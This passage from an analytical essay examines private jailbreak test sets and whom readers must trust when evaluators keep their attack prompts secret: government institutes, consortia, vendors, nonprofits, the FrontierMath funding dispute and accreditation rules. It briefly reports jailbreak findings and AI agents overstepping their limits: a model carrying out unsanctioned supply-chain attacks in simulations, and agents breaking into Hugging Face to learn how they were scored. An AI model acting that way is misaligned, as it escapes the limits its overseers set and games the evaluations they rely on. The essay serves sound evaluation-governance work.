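MLCommons has tried to fill that gap. Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons took part in a joint expert contribution to the project on responsible disclosure and plans further contributions. If the working group adopts rules like MLCommons', evaluators could have a common list of what to publish and what to show only to reviewers.

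In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. The comment period ended in March. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments' AI bodies, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. It advises evaluators to inspect test items where possible and to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. However, it explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, and evaluators will find it hard to inspect items that another organisation keeps secret.

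NIST has gone further in its new testing programme, which keeps its data hidden from developers. According to NIST (2026), the public results will give each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty. This is similar to the condition MLCommons couldn't meet. But PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with models that process images and text, not jailbreaks. Many image questions have a known right answer, so it should be much easier to measure how often the scoring is wrong.

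## Who holds the set and why they must be trusted

Most of the ways to check a secret result are still proposals or pilots, so readers mainly have to decide whether they trust the organisation that holds the prompts. They take at least four things on trust:

- The set is fair, meaning that the holder didn't choose the attacks or the judge to suit a particular company.
- No developer saw the prompts before the test.
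- The holder publishes every result, including the ones a developer dislikes.
- The holder stores the prompts safely.

Government institutes, an industry consortium, companies and nonprofits all hold private attack sets, and they fall short in different places.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, are publicly funded, so they don't depend on business from developers. Both also have many attacks, since they received all the data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. AISI develops its own attacks too, and in February 2026 it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

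The evaluators' weak point is that they may not be free to publish what they find. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so it needs their goodwill to test a model before release. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that scores AI companies on safety, outside evaluators of Anthropic's models may publish on their own, but only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

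AISI publishes unflattering findings about named models. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has been more discreet about jailbreaks. The summary of a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the main findings without naming any model. Every leading model could still be jailbroken. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

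Those figures show the public that safeguards are improving and that none is unbreakable, but they don't name the models, so a hospital choosing between two products can't see which one was broken in ten minutes. The best-supplied holder therefore gives buyers the least information. There may be good reasons for leaving out the names, since a list of the weakest models would also help attackers.

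CAISI has publicly named a company whose models did poorly, though a foreign one. It found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones to attacks that hijack an agent. A sceptic could object that CAISI, a US agency, was comparing Chinese products with American ones. The finding is easier to believe because FAR.AI, which is not part of any government, later jailbroke a newer DeepSeek model almost every time, though with a different kind of attack.

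Political pressure is harder to rule out. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have limited the independence and expertise of US federal agencies, and that their neutral technical oversight will erode. If a government told its institute to be lenient with a domestic company, nobody could tell from a published percentage.

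### An industry consortium

MLCommons relies on people from many organisations to build its tests. Goel and colleagues, who wrote the paper on version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, include employees of Google and NVIDIA, which both release their own models. MLCommons' rule against testing models that helped make the attacks doesn't cover people, who can carry knowledge back to their employers. Readers have to trust that nobody who worked on the secret attacks described them to colleagues who build safeguards.

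A consortium has a protection that the other holders lack because competitors work on the test together. NVIDIA's staff, for example, would have good reason to object if the set favoured Google. But this doesn't help against a bias that suits all the members, such as a lenient grading scale or the omission of an attack that breaks everyone's products.

MLCommons has become more open about what it publishes, and version 1.0 names every system it graded. MLCommons chose those systems itself, so the developers didn't volunteer for the test.

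If developers who request a test of their own product can decline publication when they dislike the grade, the published results can mislead readers even if every number is correct. Suppose ten products have unsafe-response rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, for an average of 11%. If the developers of the five worst products decline, the published average is 6% and the highest published rate is 10%. An evaluator that gives developers this right should at least publish how many of them used it.

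### A company that sells testing

Gray Swan says it runs each new model release on its benchmarks and publishes every result in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It also sells services to the laboratories it scores. The services listed in Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* include automated attacks, private red teaming, scores for successive versions of a model, and benchmarking on the company's own prompt injection tests.

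This makes it harder to be sure that no developer got an early look, though it doesn't mean that a laboratory can buy a good score. The automated attacks come from a language model that Gray Swan trained on strategies from its public competitions, which also supply attacks for its benchmarks. A customer could therefore practise against attacks based on similar ideas without seeing any private prompts. A customer that orders a score for every new version of its model also gets the kind of repeated feedback that lets a developer tune a model to a fixed test set. Private red-teaming clients receive full transcripts and raw data on every attempt, so readers have to trust that Gray Swan keeps those attacks out of the sets it uses for public scores.

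Gray Swan may also have scored its own product on a test that nobody else can run. It sells safety training that alters a model's weights, and on 2 December 2026 its changelog listed results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", which appears to be an NVIDIA model with a Gray Swan safety product applied.

The tracker has an independence policy on its methodology page and a way to report errors. To satisfy a sceptic, a company in this position would have to disclose in its policy which of the developers it scores are customers, how much of its revenue they provide, and whether any of them can run the private benchmarks before a release.

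Gray Swan has a real incentive to be honest. It advertises findings that developers can cite in their reports on new models, and these are useful to them only if readers believe the scores weren't bought. But the incentive works only if someone would eventually discover a dishonest score, which is less likely when the prompts are secret.

### Nonprofits and their donors

FAR.AI names the models it tests and has published very bad results for some large companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes FAR.AI as an independent nonprofit but doesn't say who funds it. FAR.AI also does red teaming for leading AI companies and leads a consortium that builds weapons-related tests for the EU's AI Office, so it has clients. It also wrote the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every leading model should withstand, so in effect it writes the tests, scores them and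 decides what counts as passing.

A nonprofit can depend on the industry without selling it anything. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the nonprofit evaluator got 6% of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Still, 38% of its income came from people who worked at two of the companies it might evaluate. Transluce published these figures, so readers can judge its independence for themselves.

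*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the pattern as common in the field. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would accept this arrangement for oil or tobacco companies, and borrows a test from the conflict policy of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

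Bak-Coleman's argument is about structure, and Bak-Coleman doesn't point to a result that anyone distorted. For an open test, the lack of an example would be a strong objection, because critics could look for distortion themselves. They can't do that with a private attack set, so the structure is much of the evidence they have.

### FrontierMath: secret from everyone except the customer

The best-known failure of trust in a secret test involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished math problems that the research group Epoch AI built in 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. To keep the problems out of training data, Epoch AI had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online writing tools.

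Epoch AI published its paper on the FrontierMath test in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which The Decoder reports it marketed with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with 2.0% for the previous best. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day in a new version of the paper.

Many of the mathematicians still didn't know about OpenAI's funding. In January 2025 a contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Most contributors had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, apologised. According to Fortune (2025), Besiroglu said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on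 them. One reader advised Epoch AI to get this agreement in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

Besiroglu also mentioned a holdout that OpenAI hadn't seen and that Epoch AI could use to check scores independently. But bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed to a statement by Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, that the holdout didn't exist yet. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but according to The Decoder he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout.

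Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. OpenAI had the questions and solutions to all but 50, and would get only the questions for those 50, which would form the holdout set.

An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the data to guide o3's development, and the company had little time to do so between the writing of the problems and the announcement. The case shows that a test set can be secret from the public while the company with the most to gain has a copy, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The precautions about email were all aimed at outsiders. The contributors couldn't have discovered the problem by inspecting the test, because the problem was in a contract they hadn't seen.

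The holdout was a sensible but weak fix. If a model's true score is 25% on both parts, its scores on the 50 hidden problems and the other 250 can easily differ by 13 points by chance, so only a large inflation would be detectable. A holdout would work even less well for jailbreaks. A developer that sees a mathematics problem still has to find the answer, whereas the right answer to a jailbreak is nearly always a refusal, so a developer that sees the prompts also knows how the model should respond.

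Epoch AI has since become much more open about its funding. It lists its donors with dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, discloses that OpenAI paid for the test and has models in the ranking. A holder of jailbreak prompts could easily do both. It could also publish the terms in each contract that determine who owns the prompts, who may read them and who may forbid disclosure. Publishing such terms would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute.

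### Guarding the prompts

Criminals and developers both have reasons to steal a collection of working jailbreaks, and increasingly the system being tested might steal it too. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how they were being scored.

If a developer steals the prompts, comparing its model's results on used and fresh prompts may eventually expose the theft. That comparison won't reveal a theft by criminals, which the holder might notice only if it logs who opens the files.

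The holder can reduce the damage by encrypting the set, giving each employee only the part they need, and keeping retired prompts offline. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, partly to protect hidden test sets. This is a useful correction because debate about security in outside testing usually concerns the developer's secrets.

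Outsiders can't see whether a holder follows any of these practices. They also have to trust it to report a theft, even though doing so would embarrass it and force it to pay for new prompts. A rule requiring holders to disclose every breach publicly within a fixed time would help more than a general promise of good security.

### Accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules

The most developed rules come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the Forum released AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, in December 2025. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose possible conflicts. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity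 group SecureBio have adopted AEF-1.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in the checklist. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses a job that ended last month or one that starts next month. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic shortly before the company's stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks, although the checklist did not require it to.

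The gap about future jobs matters more for a private attack set than for most evaluations, because an employee who leaves to work for a developer still knows the prompts. Disclosure doesn't solve that, but a waiting period would if it lasted at least as long as a prompt stays in use. If the evaluator replaced the oldest quarter of the set every three months, a former employee would know none of the current prompts after a year, though they would still know the evaluator's favourite techniques.

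The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) goes further for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like its own staff's. It asks that AI companies not own, govern or have other significant business with these evaluators, and that no payment depend on the findings. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. Evaluators would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. The condition about other business could be difficult to meet for a company like Gray Swan, which sells safety training as well as tests.

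The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has focused on how much an audit can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Labeling each audit with its level would stop a company from presenting a brief test as a thorough one. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes cards that would give readers the details behind the label, including who the auditor is, what access it had and who reviewed the work.

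Other proposals change who chooses and pays the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would help start. A shared fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any single company, but an evaluator that offended the whole industry could still lose its income.

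*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to measure against. Anthropic said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

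None of these standards, proposals or commitments appears to require a private attack set. They regulate the relationship between the evaluator and the developer and mostly leave the choice of test to the evaluator. An accredited auditor with no conflicts of interest could test a product's safeguards with prompts that have been on the internet since 2024 and still comply. The simplest addition would be to require auditors to state what share of their attack prompts the developer could have seen before the test.

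Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally to relying on auditors. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could verify, and that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. This objection applies less to jailbreak testing, because an attack success rate is a defined measurement. But it still applies in part, because the holder of a private test set withholds the evidence behind the score.

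### Developers control the access

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety testing depends on AI companies voluntarily working with outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes developers bringing in outside assessors at the times and depths the developers think will be most informative. Developers could therefore decline to invite an evaluator back after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address this pressure, because it involves no payment and nothing to disclose.

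Jailbreak evaluators depend on developers less than most other evaluators do. They can test released products by buying access as customers, and they can download open-weight models. They need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, to ensure their prompts aren't retained, and to keep an account open after thousands of attempts at misuse. An evaluator that loses a developer's cooperation can therefore usually still produce a score, but it will do so later and expose more of the set in the process.

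A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules that would entitle the European Commission to inspect a general-purpose model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, with every level of access the provider gives its employees. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would make independent verification a field of its own and could give insurers a trusted basis for pricing the risk. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed that bill or either of its two main rivals (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

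### One official set or several

If a government makes outside testing compulsory, it may want a single official attack set. That would make scores easy to compare, but every developer would then work to pass the same test, and anyone trying to steal the set would know who holds it.

Having several holders with separate test sets makes it more likely that at least one set stays secret, but it also gives criminals more places to steal working jailbreaks from. Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing its set in a given year. With a single holder, there is a 5% chance that the only test becomes worthless. With four holders, the chance of losing all four sets in the same year is about 1 in 160,000, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 18.5%.

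How many evaluators should hold a test set depends on the harm it covers. For scams, hate speech or bad medical advice, one more stolen set would change little, so several independent holders are clearly better. For biological weapons, a single theft could be disastrous, so it may be wiser to let only one or two very secure institutes hold the strongest attacks, even though fewer people could then check their results.
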